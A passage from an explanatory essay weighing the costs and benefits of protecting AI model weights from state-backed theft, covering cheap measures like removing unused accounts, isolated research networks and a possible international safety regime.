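The company in the earlier example has a 7-point lead on Epoch AI's index and gains 14 points a year. If protections slowed its progress by a tenth, it would lose 1.4 points, while a theft could wipe out the whole lead. Judged by the lead alone, the protections would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of a theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. That threshold is lower if the harm a thief could do with the model is also counted, and higher if the thief can only run the model and not build on it.

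People who favour much stronger security argue that the stakes will grow as models get better at hacking and research. They add that a company can't take back a stolen file, so improving security a year late may do little good. Sceptics reply that a determined state might break in anyway, that Chinese companies already publish good models, and that slowing American research for the sake of security gives up some of the lead it is meant to protect. They can also argue that heavy secrecy makes a company's carelessness harder to notice.

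These objections are weak against the cheaper protections. Removing unused accounts, requiring a second approval and blocking unnecessary outgoing traffic would all hinder methods that hackers linked to China have already used, and Anthropic managed much of this work within months. They are stronger against moving all research onto isolated networks now, because the loss of productivity is unknown and the benefit depends on models becoming dangerous enough that a few months' head start would do lasting harm. A company that expects such models within two years would still be wise to start on the buildings and hardware, which take a long time to put in place.

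Anthropic's policy also points to a cheaper option. If rival developers joined a credible safety regime, they would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Chinese developers could join only if Beijing agreed and both the Chinese and American governments trusted the inspectors. Until then, American companies have to plan for theft attempts backed by a state's resources.
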